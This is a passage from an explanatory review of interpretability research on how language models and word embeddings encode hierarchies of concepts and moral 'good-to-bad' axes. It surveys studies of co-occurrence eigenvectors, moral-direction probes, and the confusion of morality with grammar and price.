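Here P(i, j) is the probability that the two words co-occur, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. If two words co-occur R times as often as they would by chance, their entry in M* is 2(R − 1)/(R + 1). When R is near 1, the entry is almost the same as PMI with natural logarithms, but it always stays between −2 and 2. In the previous section's invented figures for "justice", "criminal" had a ratio of 100 and a misspelt surname had 500. Their entries in M* would be 1.96 and 1.99, so the surname's large lead in PMI almost disappears.

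The theory assumes that each entry is positive, depends only on the distance between its two words in the tree, and shrinks as that distance grows. In Wikipedia text, the average entry at each distance d roughly fits the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), so each extra step reduces the average to about 29% of its previous value. Individual pairs scatter around these averages, but the theory at first ignores this scatter.

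The tree comes from the eigenvectors of the matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the matrix only scales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Word2vec in effect builds its embeddings from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue, so those with large eigenvalues account for most of the spread among the words.

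Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally deep. The first theorem shows that the eigenvectors reflect the tree's structure. Some have the same value for all words on a level, so they vary only with depth. Each of the others corresponds to a single fork, with opposite values on its two sides and zero for every word outside it. This follows from symmetry, because a word outside the fork is equally far from both sides, so their contributions cancel.

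The second theorem orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has a positive entry for every word. Among the forks, a taller one always has a leading eigenvalue at least as large as a shorter one's, because the shorter fork's matrix is a corner of the taller one's, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. The embedding therefore separates broad branches before finer ones. The proofs extend to trees with three or more children per word, but they hold only approximately for irregular trees, which include most real taxonomies.

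### A moral tree without any valuing

Suppose "value" has two children, "justice" and "benevolence". Under "justice" are "fairness" and "desert" (what a person deserves), and under "benevolence" are "kindness" and "charity". Let the co-occurrence strength be 1 at distance 0 and halve with each step between two words in the tree. "Justice" and "fairness" are one step apart, so their strength is 0.5, which means they co-occur 1.67 times as often as expected by chance. "Fairness" and "kindness" are four steps apart, so their strength is 0.0625 and they co-occur only 1.06 times as often as expected by chance.

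To test the split between the two branches, give +1 to "justice", "fairness" and "desert", −1 to "benevolence", "kindness" and "charity", and 0 to "value". Multiplying by the matrix means adding up, for each word, its strengths with the words on the plus side and subtracting its strengths with those on the minus side:

- For "fairness", the plus side gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and the minus side gives 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.25, so the result is 1.5.
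- For "justice", the plus side gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the minus side gives 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5, so the result is again 1.5.
- For "value", the two sides are equal and the result is 0.

"Desert" gets the same value as "fairness", and every word in the other branch gets −1.5. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.5, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. The split between siblings assigns +1 to "fairness", −1 to "desert" and 0 to the rest. After multiplication, "fairness" gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every word outside the pair gets 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.75, and the same holds for "kindness" against "charity". The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because it involves six words, while each fine split involves only two.

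The seven eigenvalues are 2.64, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.32. With the decay that Nava and Wyart fitted to Wikipedia, the branch split would have an eigenvalue of 2.71 and the sibling splits 1.80. The order stays the same, but the branch split's eigenvalue is about 1.5 times the siblings' instead of twice.

Anyone given only the matrix could recover the whole tree from these patterns, but couldn't tell from it whether justice or kindness is good. A newspaper that mocked kindness and charity would produce the same branch as one that praised them, if both mentioned the words together equally often. Swapping the plus and minus signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the axis that separates justice from benevolence doesn't rank one above the other.

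The pattern with eigenvalue 2.64 is easier to misread as a ranking in which justice comes before fairness. It gives 1 to "value", about 0.97 to "justice" and "benevolence", and about 0.67 to the four words at the bottom. The general words score higher because they are closer, on average, to the rest of the tree.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart counted how often words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. They used 11,735 nouns that they could match both to one WordNet sense and to a single token of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. From these nouns they sampled 15-word trees, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. They then compared each tree's leading eigenvectors with the ones the theory predicts.

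Comparing eigenvectors one by one would be unreliable. In the moral tree, both sibling splits have an eigenvalue of 0.75, so any blend of "fairness against desert" and "kindness against charity" is an eigenvector too, and a little noise in the text decides which blend appears. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the spaces that the top k eigenvectors span, using the score

g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

where U holds the top k measured eigenvectors, V holds the top k predicted ones, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide. For a random space it is k/15 on average, or 0.2 for the top three.

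The word2vec embeddings scored well above a baseline in which Nava and Wyart shuffled words across the whole vocabulary, and also above a stricter one that kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions. The result held for trees about organisms and for trees under "cognition", whose words are closer to moral vocabulary. With seven-word trees, 144 roots qualified, and most of their trees still scored above the stricter baseline.

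However, Nava and Wyart computed these word2vec embeddings directly from M*, so the test could not have ruled out a role for co-occurrence. It does show that average decay with distance describes individual trees well despite the scatter. Gemma 2B is a harder test because it learned by predicting text, not from a co-occurrence table. Nava and Wyart tested its output embeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token, and these too came out well above both baselines. In the organism tree, the leading pattern was common to all the organisms, the next separated plants from animals, and later ones made finer splits, such as birds from fish.

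The match was much weaker inside the network. Nava and Wyart fed single words to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and took the activations at the middle layer. The scores beat the baselines, but by far less than the scores for the output embeddings did. These scores may understate the structure, because the words were given without context and Nava and Wyart didn't search for the best layer. But a model has to represent particular situations in its activations, and the evidence for the theory is weakest there.

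The theory also doesn't explain why a model like Gemma ends up with this geometry, since the proofs apply to word2vec. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) studied several kinds of network trained on the links of a graph. The embeddings came to reflect the overall shape of the graph, even though each training example contained only local information and the networks could have stored each link separately. So networks other than word2vec also learn global structure from local co-occurrences. The reason is still unknown, since obvious pressures from the architecture, the optimisation or the supervision did not account for it.

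### Children as refinements of their parents

An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), derives a similar geometry by defining a concept's vector in terms of its effect on the next word. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's final activations should make animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. If the vector also favoured mammal words over bird words, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

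This requirement fixes the geometry. The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" must be orthogonal (at a right angle) to the vector for "animal", and so must the difference between "mammal" and "animal". A subordinate concept is therefore its parent plus an orthogonal refinement:

child = parent + refinement, with parent · refinement = 0

In two dimensions, "value" could be (2, 0), "justice" (2, 1) and "benevolence" (2, −1). The refinements of "value" are (0, 1) and (0, −1), both at right angles to (2, 0). "Justice" and "benevolence" have a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 because they share a parent. Under this theory, two siblings have similar vectors even if the values they name often conflict in practice.

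Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun concepts from WordNet, using Gemma 2B's output embeddings. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and found that the embeddings of the remaining words projected onto it by almost the predicted amount. They then added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's final representation of a text. This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so individual pairs of words shifted noticeably. Because the intervention comes at the last step of the computation, these changes follow from multiplying the added direction by the output embeddings, whatever the text. The results therefore confirm the geometry of the output embeddings but don't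 show that earlier layers use it.

Park and colleagues also "whiten" the embeddings before measuring angles, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, argues that this step makes almost everything look orthogonal. It reports results from running the same code on emotion words, on nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and on random vectors from an untrained model. All seemed to show the same orthogonality. Even joy appeared unrelated to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

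Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness did not include a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for both, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, which is far from orthogonal. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. The orthogonality disappeared when a randomly chosen concept replaced the true parent, so high dimension alone doesn't produce it.

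Another of these baselines exposed an artefact. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "sandwich" be (0, 1), and let a meaningless parent category contain both words while its child contains only "dog". The parent's average is (0.5, 0.5), and the refinement, which is the child's vector minus that average, is (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5). The parent's average and the refinement are orthogonal only because one set of words contains the other. Park and colleagues removed this effect by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each concept. The orthogonality then no longer held for shuffled embeddings but still held for the real ones, which answers the critique's main objection. However, the cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness reflects that both are emotions but gives little sign that one is pleasant and the other is not.

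### Where the two accounts differ

Nava and Wyart accept that the pattern is real but dispute its origin. They applied Park's test to artificial embeddings built only from the fitted decay curve, again with separate 70% samples. These embeddings didn't come from a language model, yet their refinements were nearly orthogonal to their parents, as in Gemma. Near-orthogonality alone therefore can't show that a model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

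The accounts make different predictions in at least three places:

| | Functional account (Park and colleagues) | Co-occurrence account (Nava and Wyart) |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between parent and refinement | Exactly 90 degrees in the ideal case, with deviations due to noise or imperfect training | Close to 90 degrees, but not exact even without noise |
| Simple word embeddings such as word2vec | No prediction, since the theory concerns a language model's output probabilities | The same geometry |
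| Order of the splits | No prediction | Broad branches have larger eigenvalues than fine ones |

The results for word2vec and for the order of the splits favour the co-occurrence account, because only that account predicted them. They don't refute the functional account, because a structure that comes from text statistics could also allow the clean interventions that Park and colleagues describe. A more decisive test would use text in which a word co-occurs mostly with words from another category. If a corpus mentioned whales almost entirely alongside fish, the co-occurrence account predicts that "whale" would be on the fish branch, while the functional account predicts that it would stay with the mammals as long as the model still treated whales as mammals.

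### Deleting the co-occurrences

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the months of the year but left hierarchies unexplained. How often two months co-occur depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar, whatever the starting month. Karkada and colleagues call this a symmetry of the text, and prove that it makes word embeddings arrange the months in a circle. Language models have the same circle in their activations. Karkada and colleagues also tested whether deleting the relevant co-occurrences destroys this geometry.

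They then altered the Wikipedia statistics for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, setting every co-occurrence between two months to the level expected by chance. In embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when they computed the axes because it is also a verb.) The similarities between months also stayed close to their original values.

Co-occurrences with other words had preserved the circular order of the months. "Ski" co-occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. When Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again leaving out co-occurrences between months, the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

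The explanation again involves eigenvalues, which for the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of words that vary with the season. If many words do, deleting the links among the 12 months is too small a change to rotate the leading eigenvectors, since it alters only 144 entries of the matrix. The embedding must also have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, because with enough dimensions it could reproduce the whole matrix, including the deleted entries.

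A moral association may be hard to trace to its source or remove. Suppose a model places "justice" near "punishment". Deleting every sentence that contains both words from the training data may change little, because "court", "prison" and "guilty" would still link them. The association also need not come from any text that says justice requires punishment. This is an extrapolation, since Karkada and colleagues tested words for months rather than moral words or trees, but the mechanism requires only that many words share the same underlying theme.

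The topics people choose to write about still affect the shape of embeddings. The embeddings of historical years form a smooth curve except for kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about them. A corpus with a disproportionate amount of text about one moral controversy could similarly distort a map of values.

### From WordNet nouns to moral words

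None of these studies includes a tree of moral concepts built from real text, so extending the theory to moral vocabulary is an inference. One reason to doubt it is that moral words can be ambiguous, whereas Nava and Wyart chose nouns that they could match to a single sense. "Justice" can also mean a judge, "charity" an organisation, and "desert" a dry region. In most text, that other sense of "desert" would probably place the word far from "fairness". A language model can use context to separate such senses. Karkada and colleagues found that a model placed "May" away from the circle of months when given the bare word, but within it when the prompt said that it was a month. But the theory covers embeddings with one vector per word, and Nava and Wyart leave ambiguous words for future work.

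Opposites are also a problem for the theory, which assumes that words far apart in the taxonomy rarely co-occur. In a taxonomy with separate branches for virtues and vices, "justice" and "injustice" would be at least four steps apart if each sat two levels below a common root. Yet Mohammad and colleagues found that contrasting words co-occur more than synonyms do. A tree derived from co-occurrence would therefore tend to put "injustice" next to "justice" and "cruelty" next to "kindness", grouping moral words by subject instead of separating good from bad.

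Models can use a structure even if it comes from statistics. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. At each level of a taxonomy, they derived a direction for every parent concept, such as "part of France". They then edited the models' activations, for example by subtracting "part of France" from "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". They counted this edit as a success if Germany became the more probable answer.

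For companies and other organisations, between 46% and 75% of the edits worked, depending on the model. One edit made a model predict that the baseball player Hank Aaron was a soccer player, but a similar attempt to make LeBron James a tennis player failed. In these domains, the directions affect what the model predicts. For research topics, the most abstract of the five domains, only 12% to 19% of the edits worked. Moral concepts are also abstract, so edits to them may not work as well as edits to companies and athletes.

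Sakata and colleagues also give an example in which a direction conflicts with the model's answers. They kept only cases that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, yet one of their readings from Llama 3.1 8B placed dolphins correctly among the cetaceans and then placed the cetaceans among the fish. A researcher who relied on the directions alone would have attributed to the model a mistake that it didn't make in the test.

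Even a moral tree that a model does use would classify values without ranking them by priority. A tree that places charity under benevolence could help a model apply an instruction about benevolence to a case about charity, but it would not determine what the model should do when a charitable act is unfair.

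## A single axis from wrong to right

A tree of concepts can place charity under benevolence without indicating how good either one is. To order concepts by goodness, researchers choose a direction in embedding or activation space that is supposed to run from wrong to right, then rank words or sentences by their projections onto it. The arithmetic is the same whatever the direction represents, so most of the difficulty is in showing that the axis measures moral goodness rather than pleasantness, correct grammar or success at a task.

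### The Moral Choice Machine

An early attempt scored actions by comparing whole sentences. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, embedded a question such as "Should I murder people?" together with two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The action's score, which they call its moral bias, is

bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

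If the question has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the "yes" answer and 0.7 with the "no" answer, the bias is −0.2. Jentzsch and colleagues averaged the bias over ten questions, including "Is it okay to ...?", "Is it recommended to ...?" and "Is it polite to ...?". For murder, the answer to all three is no. Slurping soup, however, may be impolite without being wrong, and the average doesn't separate impoliteness from wrongness.

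The sentence vectors came from a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder. To choose the actions, Jentzsch and colleagues took about 20,000 verbs from a set of word2vec vectors and scored them with the formula that WEAT uses for single words. They kept the 50 verbs closest to pleasant words as "Dos" and the 50 closest to unpleasant words as "Don'ts". The moral bias of "smile" was 0.348 and that of "murder" was −0.515. Over all 100 verbs, the bias correlated with the WEAT score at 0.73. They concluded that text contains accurate imprints of people's moral choices.

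The correlation of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because the verbs come from two extremes. The Dos had an average bias of −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 within each group. Labelling every Do +1 and every Don't −1 would already give a correlation with the bias of about 0.72. The result therefore shows that the sentence embeddings separate nice verbs from nasty ones, but it shows almost nothing about the order within each group.

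That order is a poor moral ranking. "Rot" (−0.551) and "damage" (−0.664) both scored lower than "murder", and "brunch" (0.225) scored higher than "gift" (0.186). "Exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame, was among the Don'ts, presumably because people use it when they write about wrongdoing. Zero also doesn't mark the boundary between right and wrong, since the average Do was slightly negative and the two groups divided at about −0.2.

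Scores for different questions aren't comparable either. For the question of what to put in the toaster, the system correctly ranked bread (cosine 0.62) above old pizza (0.49), and old pizza above "my hamster" (0.39). But "my hamster" scored higher than "Love your parents" (0.29) did as an answer to "What is good behaviour?".

### A moral direction without answers

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, repeated the experiment with Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted for comparing sentences. The correlation with the WEAT scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88, but the gap between the two group averages alone would again produce a correlation of about 0.87. They also print the word lists behind the WEAT scores, which are partly circular because eleven of the 50 Dos, including "hug", "cuddle" and "gift", are on the list of pleasant words used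 to select the Dos.

The more influential part of the paper uses principal component analysis to derive an axis without any answers or labels. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. In two dimensions, suppose "hug" is at (3, 1), "thank" at (3, −1), "rob" at (−3, 1) and "poison" at (−3, −1). The vectors vary more in the first number than in the second, so the first component is the horizontal axis, which separates the kind acts from the harmful ones. The axis depends on which words are in the list. If the list had consisted of two dishes and two holiday destinations, the first component would probably have separated food from travel.

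Schramowski and colleagues turned several dozen verbs, most of them clearly right or wrong, such as "hug" and "torture", into questions and embedded them. With Sentence-BERT, the first principal component accounted for far more of the variation than any other, so they took it as the moral direction. No single direction stood out when they embedded the same verbs with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

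Schramowski and colleagues then projected longer phrases onto the axis. "Be a good person" fell near the good end and "kill people" at the bad end. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so positive scores here mean good. "Kill time" scored 2.32, higher than "help old people" (1.79) and "be moral" (0.55). "Marry my boyfriend" was slightly good (0.65) and "marry my girlfriend" slightly bad (−0.50). Travelling to the United States was acceptable, but travelling to Germany or North Korea was not. They suspect that historical material in Wikipedia caused the result for Germany.

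Some of these results depended on the choice of embedding. When Schramowski and colleagues scored phrases by questions and answers with the Universal Sentence Encoder, "travel to Germany" was one of the ten best. By the same method, "pursue the truth" (−0.048) scored slightly worse than "kill people" (−0.047). A phrase's position evidently reflects which words appear near its own words in the training text, so two encoders with somewhat different texts and training can score "travel to Germany" differently without either encoding a moral judgment about it.

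### Pleasantness and luck

Freire, Tan and colleagues applied the same idea to a larger benchmark, the ETHICS dataset, in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024). The dataset contains moral scenarios that crowdworkers wrote and labelled. Its utilitarian part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, and in each pair one scenario is more pleasant than the other for the person concerned. In one pair, someone eats something because it looks sweet, but it turns out to be sour. It is an apple in one scenario and a capsule of laundry detergent in the other, and the right answer is the apple.

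Freire and colleagues embedded every scenario in the training set, rescaled the embeddings and computed their principal components. They then fitted a simple classifier to the difference between the two scenarios' scores. With only one component, the classifier only has to learn from the labels which end is pleasant and where to set the threshold.

The first component of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. BERT-large, a somewhat older model, had reached 74.6% after training on all the labelled examples. So a direction that Freire and colleagues had found almost without labels was nearly as accurate as a model trained for the task.

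This result stood out among many combinations of model and prompt. Averaged over prompts and model sizes, the first component's accuracy was between 53% and 63%, depending on the model family and on whether the analysis used single scenarios or differences between pairs. With 300 components, the best accuracy was 81.84%. So in most of these models, much of the information about pleasantness lies outside the first component. The dataset also contributes to the result, because its writers made the scenarios differ in pleasantness. Freire and colleagues acknowledge this as a form of supervision.

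Several readers objected that the dataset is a poor stand-in for human values. One argued that we learn about as much about human values from a model that can predict the preferences of a simplistic pleasure-seeker as from one that can predict what people will watch. Another objected to the whole line of research, arguing that a capable system will easily learn what people want and that the hard part is getting it to care. Freire and colleagues themselves describe the dataset as a narrow, crowdsourced view of ethics that relies heavily on American English speakers and reduces wellbeing to a single number.

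The first objection seems right. Neither the apple nor the detergent raises a moral question, since nobody else is affected, and an axis that separates them measures how pleasant an experience is. The second objection restates the distinction between represented and held values. An embedding model only turns text into vectors, so its axis cannot show what a system that acts would do.

Pleasantness and morality can also get mixed up when researchers try to measure them separately. *Value as Semantic Embedding*, a workshop paper from 2023, looked for moral value and hedonic value (how good something is for oneself) in embeddings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both were separable from an unrelated attribute, but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one. An axis like this would rate lucky people as virtuous. The choice of anchor words can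 add to the problem, as the pleasant words used to identify the Moral Choice Machine's Dos include "lucky".

### Morality, grammar and price

Different kinds of goodness often occur together in ordinary text, so it is hard to tell which kind an axis measures. To address this, Cho and colleagues wrote sentences in which morality and grammar vary independently. They started with 17 sentences about acts that range from planning a massacre to donating a kidney, then wrote four versions of each, with anywhere from no grammatical errors to more than four, for a total of 68 sentences. The least grammatical version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes."

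On scales from −10 to 10, the errors lowered people's average grammar rating for the kidney sentence from 8.88 to −7.00, but their moral rating only from 9.05 to 8.66. Ratings like these are why the correlation in the human data is near zero (0.05).

A second set of 68 sentences combines the same acts with background objects of different prices. The kidney donor now notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. The price of the watch and the morality of the donation don't affect each other.

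Cho and colleagues then asked models to rate the sentences for morality, grammar and economic value. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The revised version covers about thirty models, including the GPT-5.4 family, and reports this confusion largely in open models. The table below shows some of its results. The last column uses people's moral ratings of the original acts.

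| Model | Grammar rating and human grammar rating | Grammar rating and human moral rating | Economic rating and actual price | Economic rating and human moral rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
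| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Morality affected the models' judgements of grammar and economic value, but not the other way round. All six models' moral ratings correlated at 0.97 or more with human moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar or price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the economic rating depended much more on what the person in the sentence was doing than on the price of the object.

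The two confusions also don't always occur together. Morality influenced Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings but barely its economic ones, while the reverse was true of GPT-5.4 nano. If both confusions came from a single blurred notion of "good", a model with one would probably have the other. Only the large closed models had neither. Among the models whose size is known, size was almost unrelated to either confusion, so size alone doesn't explain this. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that something about their training matters more.

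The economic results need some caution because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices rather than with people's economic ratings. A person asked to rate the economic value of a sentence about a terrorist attack, in which a passer-by happens to wear expensive headphones, might also give a low number because the attack destroys value. Grammar is the cleaner test because people took it under the same conditions and passed.

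Moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B still had a correlation of 0.40 after Cho and colleagues controlled for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model. They generated variants of the sentences and selected a set in which perplexity was the same at every level of grammaticality. They did this to check whether the ratings were correlated just because wicked acts and bad grammar are both rare in text.

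### The three axes inside the models

To see whether the confusion was also present in the activations, Cho and colleagues used the difference of means to build an axis for each kind of value. For grammar, they contrasted sentences such as "She has completed her homework" and "She have completed her homework". For economic value, they contrasted the names of expensive and cheap things, such as a Gulfstream jet and a paper aeroplane, or a thoroughbred and a rocking horse.

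The good and bad moral anchors are extreme, and they differ in more than morality. Most of the published good acts involve personal courage, such as carrying strangers out of a burning building. The bad ones include a nuclear device, a swarm of nanobots, a tailored virus and a deepfake. A difference of means would therefore pick up advanced technology along with evil. The check against people's ratings of other scenarios makes it unlikely that technology dominates the axis. Cho and colleagues also projected words for animal sizes, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of weather onto the three axes, and found no significant correlation with human ratings of those attributes.

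The axes overlapped in most of the models tested. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammar axes correlated at 0.75, and morality had a larger effect than grammar on where a sentence fell on the "grammar" axis. In one of OpenAI's embedding models, according to the February version, the grammar axis tracked human moral ratings much more closely than human grammar ratings, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.14.

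The result also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and economic positions correlated at 0.37 in layer 9 and at −0.80 in layer 17. A researcher would conclude that the model represents good deeds as valuable if they looked only at layer 9, and as cheap if they looked only at layer 17.

Cho and colleagues found similar overlaps in three models before and after their training as assistants, so assistant training isn't needed to produce them. They suspect the overlaps arise because ordinary text uses the word "good" in many ways, which may lead a model trained to predict the next word to represent different kinds of goodness similarly. Here too, the geometry could come from word statistics, though they have not tested this explanation.

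### Flipping the moral direction

If moral information interferes with judgements of grammar and price, taking it out should improve them. Cho and colleagues therefore applied their double subtraction to the moral direction while the models were giving their ratings. For a direction u of length 1 and an activation x, the edit is

x′ = x − 2(x · u)u

With u = (1, 0), the activation (3, 9) becomes (−3, 9).

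In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the edit lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68, so the direction affects moral judgement. It also raised the correlation between economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer and moved grammar ratings closer to human ones, although the effect on grammar varied between layers. Ratings of animal size didn't change. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were consistent with these.

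Flipping's success is somewhat puzzling. If a model's economic rating is the true price p plus some multiple k of the moral score m, flipping the moral part turns p + km into p − km. Since price and morality are uncorrelated in these sentences, both versions follow the true price equally well, and flipping shouldn't help. Subtracting the moral part once should help, because it removes m entirely, but this gave unreliable results in the preliminary checks. Perhaps later layers restore some of what an edit removes, so subtracting the moral part twice at one layer comes close to removing it entirely. The experiment is good evidence that the moral direction interferes with other judgements, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

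### An axis for being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the "value" of a situation is the future reward that the program can expect from it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their axis has little to do with ethics, but its name and construction make it easy to mistake for a moral one.

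Jiang and colleagues generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the next paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule, and compared the activations before and after the point where it satisfied the rule. For "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", they subtracted the average activation over the words before the dash from the average over the words after it. They then averaged these differences over all the conversations.

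The axis separated "before" from "after" very well for 25 new rules. That test alone can't rule out that the axis just marks later text, because the new conversations have the same structure. Tests on other tasks are more convincing. On competition mathematics problems, the model's activations scored higher on the axis when it answered "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?" and when it answered "no" to whether its answer was incorrect. The score dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering towards the high end made such reversals rarer, and steering towards the low end made them more common. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's own estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed.

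Among real users' prompts, "is Taiwan China?", "is palestine a country?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* scored lowest on the axis. Requests to extract a figure from a document in a fixed format scored highest. The scores probably reflect the model's prediction that it will do well at narrow tasks with a clear right answer, not a moral judgment. The pattern was absent from the version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

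A further experiment compared the axis with what models choose. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one particular word, such as "accordion", when asked to pick from a short list. Training raised the rate at which the copies picked that word from 27% to 88%. The axis ranked the preferred word highest in 21% of trials before training and in only 36.2% afterwards. The training moved the axis in the expected direction, but inferring the copies' preferences from it would usually have given the wrong word.

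Jiang and colleagues derived a second axis, which they call the boundary axis, from the same conversations by taking the difference between the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the rule and the next one, written after the first approval. They then steered the options in a user's list, without any preference training. Pushing an option up the boundary axis raised the rate at which the model picked it from 37.7% to 44.1%, while pushing it up the value axis did not raise the rate. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of likely to earn approval. They could distinguish the two kinds of "value" only by testing the axes on other tasks.

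### What the anchors decide

Researchers can build an axis from the vocabulary alone by using anchor words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built axes for 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each scale they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, rescaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. They then compared the positions of 301 words on these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So the small difference between opposites captures much of the polarity that is lost in a list of neighbours, where opposites often appear close together.

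The 28 axes overlapped considerably. Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' scores, whereas three out of 28 unrelated scales would account for about 11%. The largest component ran from bad to good. Psychologists have found the same since the 1950s in people's ratings of words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. An axis for kindness therefore partly measures goodness in general, whichever ten pairs of words define it.

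Because of this overlap, steering a word along one axis also moves it along others. If two axes of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word one unit along the first moves it 0.3 units along the second. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". Across all pairs of axes, these side effects grew with the cosine, and in the smallest model they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. A steering experiment with a "kindness" axis may change a model's answers because it also shifts beauty, softness or general pleasantness.

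Removing the overlap isn't always an improvement. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, as Park and colleagues had done, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. People, too, tend to call soft things kind, so an axis that completely separates softness from kindness no longer matches what people mean. By contrast, some models link morality with grammar, which people keep separate. The geometry looks much the same in both cases, so telling an ordinary association from a mistake requires human ratings of the same items.

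An axis that passes such checks on new items shows that a model represents something close to the attribute. If steering along the axis changes only the answers that should depend on the attribute, the model also uses it. Neither result shows how the model ranks its values. The axis gives "I lied to protect a friend" a single score, which doesn't show how much the lie lowered it or the loyalty raised it. If a betrayal and a theft get the same score, the axis can't distinguish them, though the model may well do so, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate directions for different moral concerns.

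## A network of the model's word associations

A network of word associations shows which other words contribute to a word's moral score, whereas an axis from wrong to right gives only the score. A researcher builds the network by running a word association test and linking each cue word to the responses. Xiang and colleagues did this with a language model, then spread moral scores through the network, starting from the words in a moral dictionary. They compared the result with a network built from the answers of about 90,000 people.

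### Free association as a measure

Free association appeals to psychologists because participants name words instead of stating opinions. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, cite evidence that people's free associations correlate with their stable implicit attitudes, which may conflict with their stated beliefs. They also warn against confusing association with co-occurrence. For example, someone who sees "banana" may think of "yellow", even though people have little reason to write that a banana is yellow.

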